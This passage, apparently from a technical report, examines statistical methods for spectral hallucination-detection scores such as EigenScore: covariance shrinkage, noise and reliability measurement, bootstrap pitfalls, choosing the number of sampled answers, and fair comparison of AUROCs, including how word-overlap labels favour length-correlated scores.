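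The extra noise may be worth accepting if ρ separates prompts that the total variance doesn't. Going from 20 equally variable directions to 200 raises the typical log ρ by 0.30, well above the noise. Going from 20 to 30 raises it by 0.10, slightly less than one standard deviation. Using one common ρ for all prompts avoids the noise, but then the score is practically the trace. It is simpler to report total variance and participation ratio separately and combine them with weights chosen on labelled prompts, whereas the shrunken log-determinant fixes the relative weights by a formula that wasn't designed to detect errors.

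### Moving each eigenvalue separately

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, introduced a method that adjusts each eigenvalue separately and still keeps the sample eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d. Given these eigenvectors, the eigenvalues that minimise the squared error are uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance along each one. The method uses random-matrix theory to approximate these values from the distribution of the sample eigenvalues, without knowing Σ.

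That method required fewer dimensions than samples. Ledoit and Wolf (2013), in *Spectrum Estimation*, extended it to the opposite case. They first search for a set of d population eigenvalues τ₁, …, τ_d that would produce sample eigenvalues like the observed ones. Each positive sample eigenvalue then gets its own adjusted value, and all the zeros get a common value,

1 / ((d/n − 1)m), where m solves 1/m = (1/n) Σᵢ τᵢ/(1 + τᵢm)

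and n is the number of samples, or K − 1 after centring. If every population eigenvalue is 1, the solution is m = 1/(d/n − 1), and the common value is 1, as it should be.

The common value estimates the average true variance in the directions the sample missed. Suppose a total variance of 1 is spread equally over 30 directions. Nine sample directions capture about 9/30 of it, which leaves 0.7 to divide among the other 4,087 directions, or 0.000171 each. The formula gives the same figure when given the true population eigenvalues (although the theory assumes none of them is zero). Linear shrinkage with the best ρ gives 0.000189.

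So even an ideal nonlinear method replaces 4,087 different variances with one number, and the log-determinant again depends mainly on that number. The practical method also has to infer 4,096 population eigenvalues from nine positive sample eigenvalues, and many sets would fit about equally well. The 2012 paper notes that linear shrinkage already captures most of the possible improvement when the ratio of dimensions to samples is large, and here the ratio is 455. *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (Lin and Pan, 2024) proves how fast the individual adjusted values converge, but the result excludes directions with zero sample variance, which are nearly all the directions here.

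### Why a better matrix can give a worse score

Squared matrix error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, whereas a log-determinant is as sensitive to a proportional error in a tiny eigenvalue as in a large one. Suppose 30 equally variable directions hold 99 per cent of the variance and the other 4,066 share the remaining 1 per cent. For ten Gaussian answers, the best linear shrinkage has ρ = 0.78 and removes 78 per cent of the expected squared error. But it assigns the directions missed by the sample about 77 times the true variance of the weak directions. That mistake accounts for less than 1 per cent of the remaining squared error, yet it makes the log-determinant about −35,000 when the true value is about −52,600.

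A different loss function would penalise this error more heavily. Ledoit and Wolf (2018), in *Optimal estimation of a large-dimensional covariance matrix under Stein's loss*, derive the best nonlinear shrinkage for

(1/d)[tr(Σ⁻¹Σ̂) − log det(Σ⁻¹Σ̂)] − 1,

which is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the corresponding Gaussians. If Σ̂ and Σ share their eigenvectors, an eigenvalue that is q times too large adds (q − 1 − log q)/d to this loss. For q = 77 the bracket is about 72, and for a correct eigenvalue it is zero. The best adjustment of the eigenvalues therefore depends on the loss. But even Stein's loss judges the whole matrix, so minimising it doesn't guarantee the most accurate log-determinant.

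Ranking prompts does not require accurate scores, because adding the same error to every score leaves their order unchanged. Estimating each prompt's matrix more accurately could even worsen the ranking if the remaining errors in the scores varied more from prompt to prompt.

Designing shrinkage for the task appears to help in another detection problem. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (Robinson and Latimer, 2025) derives a nonlinear adjustment for testing whether a new observation has the same mean as a reference set. The adjustment maximises the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. At a significance level of 0.0001, power was up to 50 per cent higher than with the leading linear and nonlinear alternatives. The paper's main results require fewer dimensions than samples, so the adjustment doesn't carry over directly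 to ten answers.

Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Validated Loss-Based Covariance Matrix Estimator Selection in High Dimensions*, recommend choosing among estimators by cross-validation, with a loss that reflects the purpose of the analysis. Their procedure fits each candidate to some of the observations and tests it on the rest. For an uncertainty score, it makes more sense to hold out prompts than answers, so one would choose the type of shrinkage by its AUROC on some labelled prompts and evaluate it on others. Splitting a prompt's ten answers would leave even fewer to estimate each covariance matrix, and would still test how accurate the matrix is rather than how well the score ranks prompts.

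### Borrowing the covariance of other prompts

The identity target assumes equal variance in all directions, which is clearly false for embeddings. An alternative target is a pooled matrix P, computed by centring the answers to each of many prompts separately and averaging the resulting covariances. The estimate for one prompt is then (1 − ρ)S + ρP. Ledoit and Wolf used a structured target of this general kind in earlier work on stock returns, where there can be over a thousand stocks but only 120 months of data. They shrank the sample covariance towards a model in which a single market index drives the correlations between stocks.

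If P and ρ are the same for every prompt, the problem of the 4,087 missing directions disappears from the ranking. The log-determinant equals

log det(ρP) + log det(I + [(1 − ρ)/ρ]P⁻¹S).

The first term is constant, and the second depends on at most nine eigenvalues of P⁻¹S, which measure a prompt's variation relative to what is typical for each direction. Rescaling P to match each prompt's total variance removes this benefit, because the first term then varies between prompts and dominates as before.

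Pooling can also reduce noise. If every prompt's covariance were a multiple of the same matrix, dividing by P would make the answers vary equally in all 4,096 directions. Ten Gaussian answers would then be enough to estimate a prompt's multiple to within about 0.7 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the total variance when only 20 directions matter. But this precision comes from giving weak directions the same influence as strong ones. If the weak directions mostly reflect irrelevant differences in wording or punctuation, the score will mostly measure those differences.

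Estimating P requires many prompts. Each prompt with ten answers gives nine independent deviations, so 500 prompts give 4,500, barely more than the number of dimensions. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the pooled variance in some directions would then be about 0.2 per cent of its true value, and dividing by it would greatly exaggerate any variation there. It would take about 5,300 prompts to keep the pooled variance above half its true value in every direction. With fewer, P itself needs shrinkage or a ridge.

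The main assumption is that different prompts vary in similar directions. This is plausible for differences in wording but doubtful for differences in content, since the direction that separates two film actors need not resemble the one that separates two dates. Ledoit and Wolf (2013) warn that an estimator based on the wrong structure can be arbitrarily bad, and that the structure can't be verified from the data alone. With many prompts, one can partly check the assumption by building P from half of them and testing whether it predicts the other half's directions of variation better than the identity matrix does.

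### Evidence from harmful-prompt detection

None of the shrinkage papers above tests a score computed from sampled answers. The closest evidence comes from a different use of language-model embeddings. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, which detects harmful prompts before the model answers. At each layer, HERALD finds the direction that best separates the last-token hidden states of harmful and safe training prompts. This requires inverting a covariance matrix pooled over many prompts. HERALD then summarises a new prompt's positions along these directions in seven features and passes them to a small classifier.

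Mohammad and Bayazıt compared four ways of handling the covariance. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B and for the comparison with only 100 training examples.

| Covariance | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal entries only | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Some regularization is clearly essential here, but the choice between a ridge and Ledoit–Wolf makes little difference with the full training set. The gap is 0.3 points, and 0.3 and 0.4 points for the two other models in the comparison, all below the 0.5 points that the paper treats as statistically significant. With 100 examples, the ridge is ahead by 2.1 points. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce and that the fixed ridge does worse.

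Another comparison in the paper suggests that the covariance contributes little to this task. Subtracting the average safe embedding from the average harmful one, without a covariance, gives an F1 of 85.8 for the same model. An unregularized inverse does far worse than this, and a well-regularized one does half a point better. These results don't show which method is better for sampled answers, because HERALD inverts one matrix shared by all prompts, whereas a spectral score computes a separate log-determinant for each prompt from ten answers. They are still a reason to include a tuned fixed ridge in any test of shrinkage, since the estimated weight had no advantage over it when examples were scarce.

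## Measuring the noise of a score on one's own prompts

The standard deviations calculated so far assume Gaussian answers. Real answers repeat and cluster, so anyone who relies on a score should measure its noise directly by asking the model the same questions again.

### Splitting the variance

A user can measure a score's noise by drawing several independent sets of K answers for each prompt in a random subset, then computing the score separately on every set with all settings fixed. Any other random parts of the method, such as machine-written rewordings of the question, should be redrawn for each set too. Freezing EigenScore's truncation cut-offs keeps the order of the questions from adding noise.

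The table shows invented scores for five prompts with three sets of ten answers each.

| Prompt | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average | Variance among sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| E | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.21 |

The within-prompt variance W is the average of the last column, 0.294. The five averages have a variance of 0.825, but this overstates the real differences between prompts, because an average of three sets still contains a third of the noise. The between-prompt variance is therefore B = 0.825 − 0.294/3 = 0.727. Reliability is the share of a single score's variance that comes from real differences between prompts:

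R = B/(B + W) = 0.727/1.021 = 0.71.

With two sets per prompt, the correlation between the first and second scores across prompts also estimates the reliability. Five prompts are far too few in practice. If the scores are roughly normal, the true reliability is 0.7 and each prompt has three sets, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 with five prompts and about 0.04 with 100.

Reliability depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the score. With the same noise but a more uniform collection of prompts, with a between-prompt variance of 0.2, reliability would be only 0.40. Adding some trivially easy questions would raise reliability without making any score more precise. The within-prompt standard deviation, here √0.294 = 0.54, is therefore worth reporting too. It matters most to anyone using a threshold. If a system declines to answer when the score exceeds 2.6, a prompt whose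 scores average 2.9 over many sets would still get an answer about 29 per cent of the time.

High reliability doesn't show that a score measures uncertainty. A score equal to the question's length would be perfectly reliable, and one that mostly counts distinct strings could be highly reliable too.

### What noise costs in AUROC

A simple model shows how noise affects detection. Suppose that, without noise, the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that the wrong answers average Δ higher. The AUROC is then Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Independent noise widens both distributions and leaves Δ alone, so the AUROC becomes

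Φ(√R × Δ/(σ√2)).

A noise-free AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to a value of 0.772 inside the brackets. At a reliability of 0.7, that value shrinks to 0.837 × 0.772 = 0.646, and the AUROC falls to 0.74.

Here R is the reliability among right answers alone or wrong answers alone. Pooling the two groups gives a higher reliability, because the gap between them counts as real variance. If the pooled reliability is 0.7 and the groups are the same size, the AUROC falls to 0.73.

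Averaging the scores from m independent sets divides the noise variance by m. Reliability then rises to

mR/(1 + (m − 1)R),

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to a score with a reliability of 0.7 at ten answers.

| Answers, in sets of ten | Reliability | Noise ÷ true standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.741 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.758 |
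| 40 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.768 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.774 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.780 |

### Why the formula is only approximate for a larger K

Most users would compute one score from 20 answers rather than average two scores from ten answers each. The formula assumes that extra answers only reduce the noise, but the expected value of most spectral scores depends on the number of answers, K. If it shifts more for some prompts than for others, the between-prompt variance changes too.

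The formula can underestimate the reliability gained from more draws. In the earlier example, half the prompts have 50 equally likely answers and half have 12. If the score is the number of distinct answers, ten draws give average scores of 9.1 and 7.0 and a reliability of 0.57. The formula predicts 0.73 for 20 draws, but the actual reliability is 0.88 because the maximum possible score rises and the averages move further apart, to 16.6 and 9.9.

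The formula can also be too optimistic. In one example, Gaussian answers vary equally in 12 directions, and prompts differ only in the overall scale of the variation. For the average log eigenvalue without a ridge, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.198 with ten answers but 0.270 with 12, because the last few vectors have almost no new directions left. If reliability is 0.70 with ten answers, the formula predicts 0.74 with 12, but reliability falls to 0.56. The only safe course is to measure reliability at each K being considered.

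### Why the ordinary bootstrap misleads

The usual way to estimate the noise without paying for fresh answers is the bootstrap, which draws ten answers with replacement from the original ten, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed scores is meant to approximate the spread across fresh sets of ten answers.

The bootstrap works badly for a log-determinant. A resample of ten answers contains on average only 6.5 different ones, and the chance that it contains no repeats is about 1 in 2,750. Every repeat adds a zero eigenvalue, which lowers the score. For Gaussian answers with a total variance of 1 spread equally over 4,096 directions, and with EigenScore's ridge of 0.001, the score is close to 0 for nearly every fresh set, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The bootstrap scores average about −2.2, and their standard deviation of about 0.63 is 90 times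 too large because it reflects how many repeats each resample contains.

Repeated answers in the resamples also bias entropy scores downward, even though these scores have no ridge. For ten orthogonal answers, the von Neumann entropy is 2.30, but its average over resamples is 1.77.

The problem goes beyond exact repeats and log-determinants. El Karoui and Purdom studied it in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016), using simulations of 1,000 samples in up to 500 dimensions. When all population eigenvalues were equal, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest sample eigenvalue about fourfold with 100 dimensions and up to 60-fold with 500. Its estimate of the bias was also sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Confidence intervals based on the bootstrap variance usually contained the true eigenvalue, but only because they were much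 too wide.

El Karoui and Purdom explain that resampling amounts to giving each observation a random weight. Weighted Gaussian data behave like data from a distribution in which some vectors are much longer than others, and in high dimensions this produces a different spectrum. They also prove that, as the numbers of samples and dimensions grow together, the resampled spectrum converges to a fixed shape. For Gaussian data, this shape differs from that of the original sample's spectrum. More resamples therefore don't help, because their spectra all cluster around the wrong one.

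The bootstrap does work in one case, for studying a few large eigenvalues that differ from one another and are much larger than the rest. Answers that vary mainly in two or three directions might produce such eigenvalues, but the result is for large samples, and ten is very few. The exception does not cover a log-determinant, which depends heavily on the small eigenvalues.

Statisticians have developed replacements for the ordinary bootstrap. The method in *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions* (2017) draws new data from a fitted distribution instead of reusing the observations. It applies to statistics that sum a function over the eigenvalues, and it performed very well in simulations, including some with more dimensions than samples. *A Bootstrap Method for Spectral Statistics in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (2022) also shows numerically that the ordinary bootstrap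 breaks down, and develops a similar method for data whose vectors vary more in length. This second method requires an estimate of the population spectrum, as *Computationally tractable nonparametric bootstrap of high-dimensional sample covariance matrices* (2024) notes. Ten answers are too few to estimate that spectrum, and neither method's fitted distribution would reproduce the output of a model that alternates between two fixed strings.

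### Jackknife, subsampling and fresh draws

The jackknife leaves out one answer at a time, so it never creates a repeat. With ten answers, it computes ten scores from nine answers each and estimates the variance of the full score as 0.9 times the sum of their squared deviations from their average. For Gaussian answers and the average log eigenvalue without a ridge, the expected jackknife variance is ψ′((D − K + 2)/2)/K, where K is the number of answers, D is the number of equal directions and ψ′ is again the derivative of the digamma function. This expectation can be calculated because leaving out an answer removes exactly that vector's height above the span of the other nine, and the heights have known distributions.

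| Equal directions | True standard deviation, K = 10 | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 30 | 0.091 | 0.098 |
| 12 | 0.198 | 0.254 |

The jackknife is accurate when directions far outnumber answers, but it overestimates the noise by 28 per cent in the last row. The estimate from a single prompt is very noisy, so it is better to average the variances over many prompts before taking the square root.

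Repeated answers are a more serious problem. If the model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and a different one otherwise, all ten answers are the same in 35 per cent of sets. Leaving one out then barely changes the score, so the jackknife estimate for EigenScore is almost zero, although the next set could easily contain the other answer and score much higher. An entropy score has the same problem at the opposite extreme, when all ten answers are orthogonal. The nine-answer scores are then identical and the estimate is zero, even if the next set would contain repeats.

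Subsampling without replacement computes the score on random halves of the ten answers. If the score were a plain average over answers, random halves would vary exactly as much as independent sets of ten, because the smaller size doubles the variance and drawing from a pool of only ten halves it. For a spectral score the match is only approximate, and the halves vary around the expected value for K = 5. Subsampling also can't reveal meanings that none of the ten answers expressed. El Karoui and Purdom caution that the theory behind subsampling needs subsamples that are very large relative to the dimension.

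| Method | Extra answers per prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws, three sets in all | 20 | Cost of generation |
| Jackknife | None | Can estimate zero noise when answers are all identical or all unrelated |
| Random halves | None | Scores belong to K = 5 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | None | Repeats distort the spectrum |

Generating the answers takes nearly all the compute. Li and colleagues report that computing the embeddings for 5,000 trivia questions took about three minutes on one high-end GPU, and the determinants a few seconds. The jackknife therefore adds almost no compute and can be run on every prompt. Fresh draws for 100 prompts require 2,000 extra answers, a modest addition to a full evaluation, and they are the only method here that makes no assumption about the distribution of the answers. A sensible compromise is to use fresh draws on a subset of prompts and check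 whether the jackknife gives similar variances on them. If it does, the jackknife can flag unusually noisy prompts in the rest of the set.

### Two null checks

Reliability shows whether a score is repeatable. Computing a repeatable score on data known to lack structure helps show what it responds to.

The first check is to take one answer from each of ten different prompts, compute the score as if they were ten answers to one prompt, and repeat this a few hundred times. Because the answers have no question in common, the resulting scores are close to the highest one should expect. Schaeffer and colleagues measured cosines of 0.11 between answers to different prompts and 0.7 between different ideas in response to one prompt. If every pair of unit vectors had the same cosine and their coordinates averaged zero, EigenScore would be about −0.04 in the first case and −0.88 in the second. Paraphrases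 with a cosine of 0.95 would score −2.45.

If many real prompts score as high as the mixed sets, the score has hit its ceiling and can't rank those prompts. A wider kernel or a larger K may help. If the mixed sets score barely higher than typical prompts, the embedding probably encodes something other than content, such as the position of the last token or a shared format. The ten prompts should ask for the same kind of answer, such as a year or a person's name, because differences in length and format will otherwise inflate the mixed scores.

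The second check replaces the answers with synthetic Gaussian vectors that have the same total variance. These vectors should follow the typical pattern of variation in other prompts' answers, because spreading the variance equally over all 4,096 coordinates would be unrealistic. Subtracting each prompt's average from its answers, for several hundred prompts, gives a pool of deviations. Multiplying every deviation by its own random normal number and adding the results gives one synthetic vector. A synthetic set consists of ten such vectors, all scaled by the same factor to match the tested prompt's total variance. If the score doesn't subtract the average answer, the tested prompt's average must be added back to each vector. This method reproduces the pooled covariance without forming a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

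If most prompts' real scores fall within the range of their synthetic ones, the score contains little information about individual prompts beyond the total variance, which is much simpler to compute. Scores far outside the range show that something other than total variance affects them, but not necessarily disagreement about content. Exact repeats alone will push a real log-determinant far below the synthetic ones, because Gaussian vectors never coincide. This check is therefore best run separately on prompts without repeats.

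### Published sweeps over the number of answers

Few papers report the noise of individual scores, but several report how detection improves with more answers. Chen and colleagues varied the number of answers, K, from 5 to 40 and found that EigenScore's AUROC levelled off at about 15 answers, as described earlier. Their main experiments used ten, where AUROC was still rising. EigenScore outperformed two simpler measures at every K, one based on word overlap between answers and the other on token probabilities. The token-probability measure changed least with K, probably because it averages a quantity computed separately for each answer.

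Li and colleagues found that Semantic Volume generally improved with more samples, with diminishing returns, and settled on 20. Their most detailed figures are for detecting ambiguous questions with two larger encoders. Between 5 and 25 rewordings, the F1 score ranged only from 66.9 to 68.1 per cent, and accuracy from 56.8 to 58.4 per cent. Half the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so labelling every question as ambiguous would already give an F1 score of 66.7 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Extra noise could not lower results this close to the baselines by much, so their small variation is very little evidence of how many samples the score needs.

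In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) ran a broader sweep of sample counts, though not for spectral scores. Their black-box scorers use only the text of the answers, and most compare one original answer with m others, by exact match, cosine similarity or a classifier that detects contradictions. They tested m = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for four models on six sets of 1,000 questions. The gains diminished as m grew, but the overall improvement could still be large. For GPT-4o on multiple-choice commonsense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54–0.57 to 0.75–0.80. Part of this gain may come from finer-grained scores, since a single comparison between multiple-choice answers gives little more than a match or a mismatch.

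Sampling more answers didn't help when the answers were nearly identical. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its original answer in 99 to 100 per cent of samples on two of the question sets, so the scorers had almost nothing to measure. A reliability study would identify such prompts in advance, because the within-prompt and between-prompt variance would both be close to zero.

### What a plateau in AUROC shows

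When AUROC plateaus, more answers no longer noticeably improve the ranking for those questions and that model, but the scores may still be noisy. In the earlier table, going from 40 answers to 80 raises AUROC by only 0.006, which would be hard to see on a plot, yet it reduces the noise by 29 per cent. At 40 answers, the noise is still a third as large as the real differences between prompts.

A plateau in AUROC does not show that the score has reached its population value, since EigenScore keeps drifting as K grows and an entropy estimate can remain far too low. AUROC can also level off for reasons unrelated to sampling. Sampling more answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every answer, or correct mistakes in the labels.

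A stable AUROC across repeated experiments is also weak evidence that individual scores are precise. Li and colleagues ran their trivia experiment three times and found a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points around an AUROC of 79.7. Each AUROC averages over 5,000 questions, so most of the noise in individual scores cancels. In the two-group model, a score with a reliability of 0.7 would give a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, and three runs are too few to distinguish that from 0.16.

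### Choosing K

A pilot study can settle how many answers to sample per prompt for a particular model and set of prompts. One could draw 40 answers to each of about 100 labelled prompts, 4,000 in all, then divide each prompt's answers into eight sets of five, four of ten and two of 20, and measure reliability at each size, separately among right and wrong answers. This avoids the need for the Spearman–Brown formula in the range that matters, from five to 20 answers. Repeating the split at random and averaging the results gives a more precise estimate from the same answers.

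For ranking, a suitable K is the smallest at which the expected loss of AUROC is acceptable. If the noise-free AUROC is 0.78, keeping the loss to 0.02 requires a reliability of 0.84, and keeping it to 0.01 requires 0.92. By the formula, a score with a reliability of 0.7 at ten answers needs about 22 answers to reach 0.84 and about 46 to reach 0.92. The lower number is close to the 20 that the EigenScore and Semantic Volume papers recommend, and the higher one requires about twice as many answers to gain 0.01 of AUROC. If many prompts are at the score's ceiling, a larger K may help more than the formula predicts.

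When a score is compared with a threshold, its within-prompt standard deviation near the threshold matters more than its overall reliability. Most prompts will be far enough from the threshold that ten answers are sufficient, so drawing extra answers only for the borderline prompts saves computation. The extra answers should form a second set of ten, whose score is averaged with that of the first. Pooling all 20 answers into one set would change the score's expected value, and the threshold would no longer apply.

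## Comparing two scores fairly

Published comparisons of uncertainty scores usually rest on differences in AUROC, many of them only a few thousandths. A gap that small could come from the formulas, but also from different sampled answers, a more favorable choice of layer for one score, faulty labels or chance. Careful design removes most of the other explanations, and a statistical test addresses chance.

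### Changing only the score

The simplest safeguard is to generate K answers to each prompt once, store them with their embeddings, and compute every score from the stored files. All scores should also be evaluated against the same label for each answer. Li, Fang and colleagues built *OpenHalDet* this way, also storing token probabilities and hidden states.

A comparison of formulas must use the same embeddings for each formula. If the comparison is between complete methods, each method may use its own layer or encoder, but each should get the same number of settings to try.

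Researchers should choose those settings on prompts that are not used in the final test. Suppose four settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of the four will look about 0.005 better than it is, and the best of 20 about 0.009 better. In their temperature experiments, Wang and colleagues report effective rank's best result from four choices of layers for each dataset. The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of score. In their Llama-2-7B results on biomedical questions, switching from the middle layer to the last raises effective rank's AUROC by 0.0034, while effective rank's lead over EigenScore is 0.0014.

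### The standard error of an AUROC

A different set of prompts would give a different AUROC, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. The usual way to estimate it comes from Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson, who published it in 1988. For each wrong answer, find the share of right answers that score lower. For each right answer, find the share of wrong answers that score higher. Ties count as half. Both sets of shares average to the AUROC, and their variances give its standard error:

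SE² = V(wrong)/n(wrong) + V(right)/n(right).

In the example used earlier to define AUROC, the wrong answers scored 2.9 and 1.4, and the right ones 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8. The shares are 1 and 2/3 for the wrong answers, and 1, 1 and 1/2 for the right ones. The variances of these two sets of shares are 0.056 and 0.083, so the AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of √(0.056/2 + 0.083/3) = 0.24.

With 500 right and 500 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.76, the two-group normal model gives a variance of about 0.056 for each group and a standard error of 0.015, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.79. The standard error depends most on the number of answers with the scarcer label. With 900 right and 100 wrong answers, it rises to 0.025, although the number of prompts is the same.

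The AUROCs of two scores tested on the same prompts tend to rise and fall together, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both. DeLong's paired test accounts for this by subtracting one score's share from the other's for each answer, then applying the same formula to the differences. If both AUROCs have standard error s and their correlation is r, their difference has standard error s√(2(1 − r)). The table uses s = 0.015.

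| Correlation of the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | Smallest lead significant at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate prompts) | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The published AUROCs alone don't reveal the correlation. Readers need the scores for each prompt, or the result of a paired test.

An alternative is to bootstrap over whole prompts, which leaves every matrix and score intact, whereas resampling the ten answers within a prompt distorts the spectrum. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 such resamples, the same ones for both scores in each comparison. If a test set contains several labelled answers to one question, the resampling should keep them together because they are not independent.

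Each prompt has its own random draw of K answers, so either method already includes the noise from sampling answers. Redrawing the answers for the same prompts shows how much of the total noise comes from sampling them, and averaging each score's AUROC over the draws reduces that part.

### Effective rank against EigenScore

In their paper of October 2025, Wang and colleagues report these AUROCs for Llama-2-7B with ten answers per question.

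| Dataset | Effective rank | EigenScore | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.7877 | 0.7802 | +0.0075 |
| SQuAD (questions about passages) | 0.7212 | 0.7199 | +0.0013 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.8447 | 0.8433 | +0.0014 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.7029 | 0.7056 | −0.0027 |
| Average | 0.7641 | 0.7623 | +0.0018 |

The average lead of 0.0018 comes entirely from TriviaQA, because the differences on the other three datasets cancel exactly. The paper gives no test-set sizes, error bars or significance tests, so readers cannot distinguish this lead from noise on the published evidence. If each dataset had 1,000 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.0024 if the two scores' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.95, and 0.0011 if it is 0.99. The lead would not be significant in either case. Significance would require about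 6,700 questions per dataset at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1,300 at 0.99.

The experiments with more answers also suggest considerable noise. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, effective rank's AUROC is 0.741 with 10 answers, 0.776 with 15 and 0.744 with 20. EigenScore's is 0.734, 0.765 and 0.725. A benefit from extra answers should not disappear when more are added, so much of this movement is probably chance. The two scores also move together, so a paired test would help in comparing them.

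The results for all three models are more favourable to effective rank. With ten answers, it outperforms EigenScore in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.0035. If the scores were equally good and the 12 comparisons were independent, a split this lopsided would occur 0.6 per cent of the time. The comparisons probably share questions across models, so the true probability is higher. Still, effective rank may have a small real advantage under these conditions, about a fifth of the gain that the earlier noise model predicts from sampling 20 answers instead of ten.

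### What three trials capture

Semantic Volume's lead over semantic entropy is much larger on trivia questions, where it scores 79.7 per cent against 73.9. The standard deviation, as mentioned earlier, is 0.16 points over three trials.

If the three trials used the same questions, their standard deviation of 0.16 measures only the noise from drawing new answers. It leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, which is larger here. With 5,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Three trials are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the results are normally distributed, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.0.

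After this correction, the lead of 5.8 points is still too large to attribute plausibly to chance. Even without pairing, its standard error is about 0.9 points, so the lead is about six standard errors. However, neither the trials nor the standard error can rule out an advantage due to tuning or to the labels.

### How word-overlap labels favoured some scores

Many studies label an answer right or wrong using ROUGE-L, a measure of its word overlap with a reference answer. The F1 version of ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to detection results when a language model assigns the labels instead.

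They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.0 for the uncertainty scores and once at temperature 0.1 for labelling. The word-overlap label counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.3. For the alternative label, GPT-4o-mini compared the answer with the reference and classified it as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

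The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own answer.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
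| Length of the labelled answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Average length of the ten answers | 0.825 | 0.654 | 0.890 | 0.643 |

When the judge's labels replace the word-overlap labels, EigenScore's AUROC falls by 0.130 on Llama and 0.204 on Mistral, much more than the standard errors of about 0.01. EigenScore also goes from ahead of semantic entropy to behind it. Janiak and colleagues report the drops as 19.0 and 30.4 per cent, but they divide by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the original AUROC gives 15.9 and 23.4 per cent.

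Length explains much of the change. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model answers correctly in a 12-word sentence ending in "1813", but its ROUGE-L against the one-word reference is only 2/13 = 0.15. With a one-word reference, any answer of more than five words counts as wrong. Mistral often ignored the instruction to be brief, so its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8 per cent by word overlap but 39.0 per cent by the judge's labels. A score that rises with length will predict word-overlap labels well, and EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. With word-overlap labels, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, although the repetition added no information.

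Word overlap can also accept a wrong answer. "23 episodes" has a ROUGE-L of 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes", enough to pass both this threshold and the stricter one of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues used. They argue that ROUGE-L is reliable for short answers, and the results of Janiak and colleagues partly support this. When five example questions with short answers were added to the prompt, the labels from word overlap and the judge agreed better. For Llama, EigenScore's average AUROC over the three datasets was then 0.761 with word overlap and 0.747 with the judge. For Mistral, the gap was still substantial, with 0.760 for word overlap and 0.694 for the judge.

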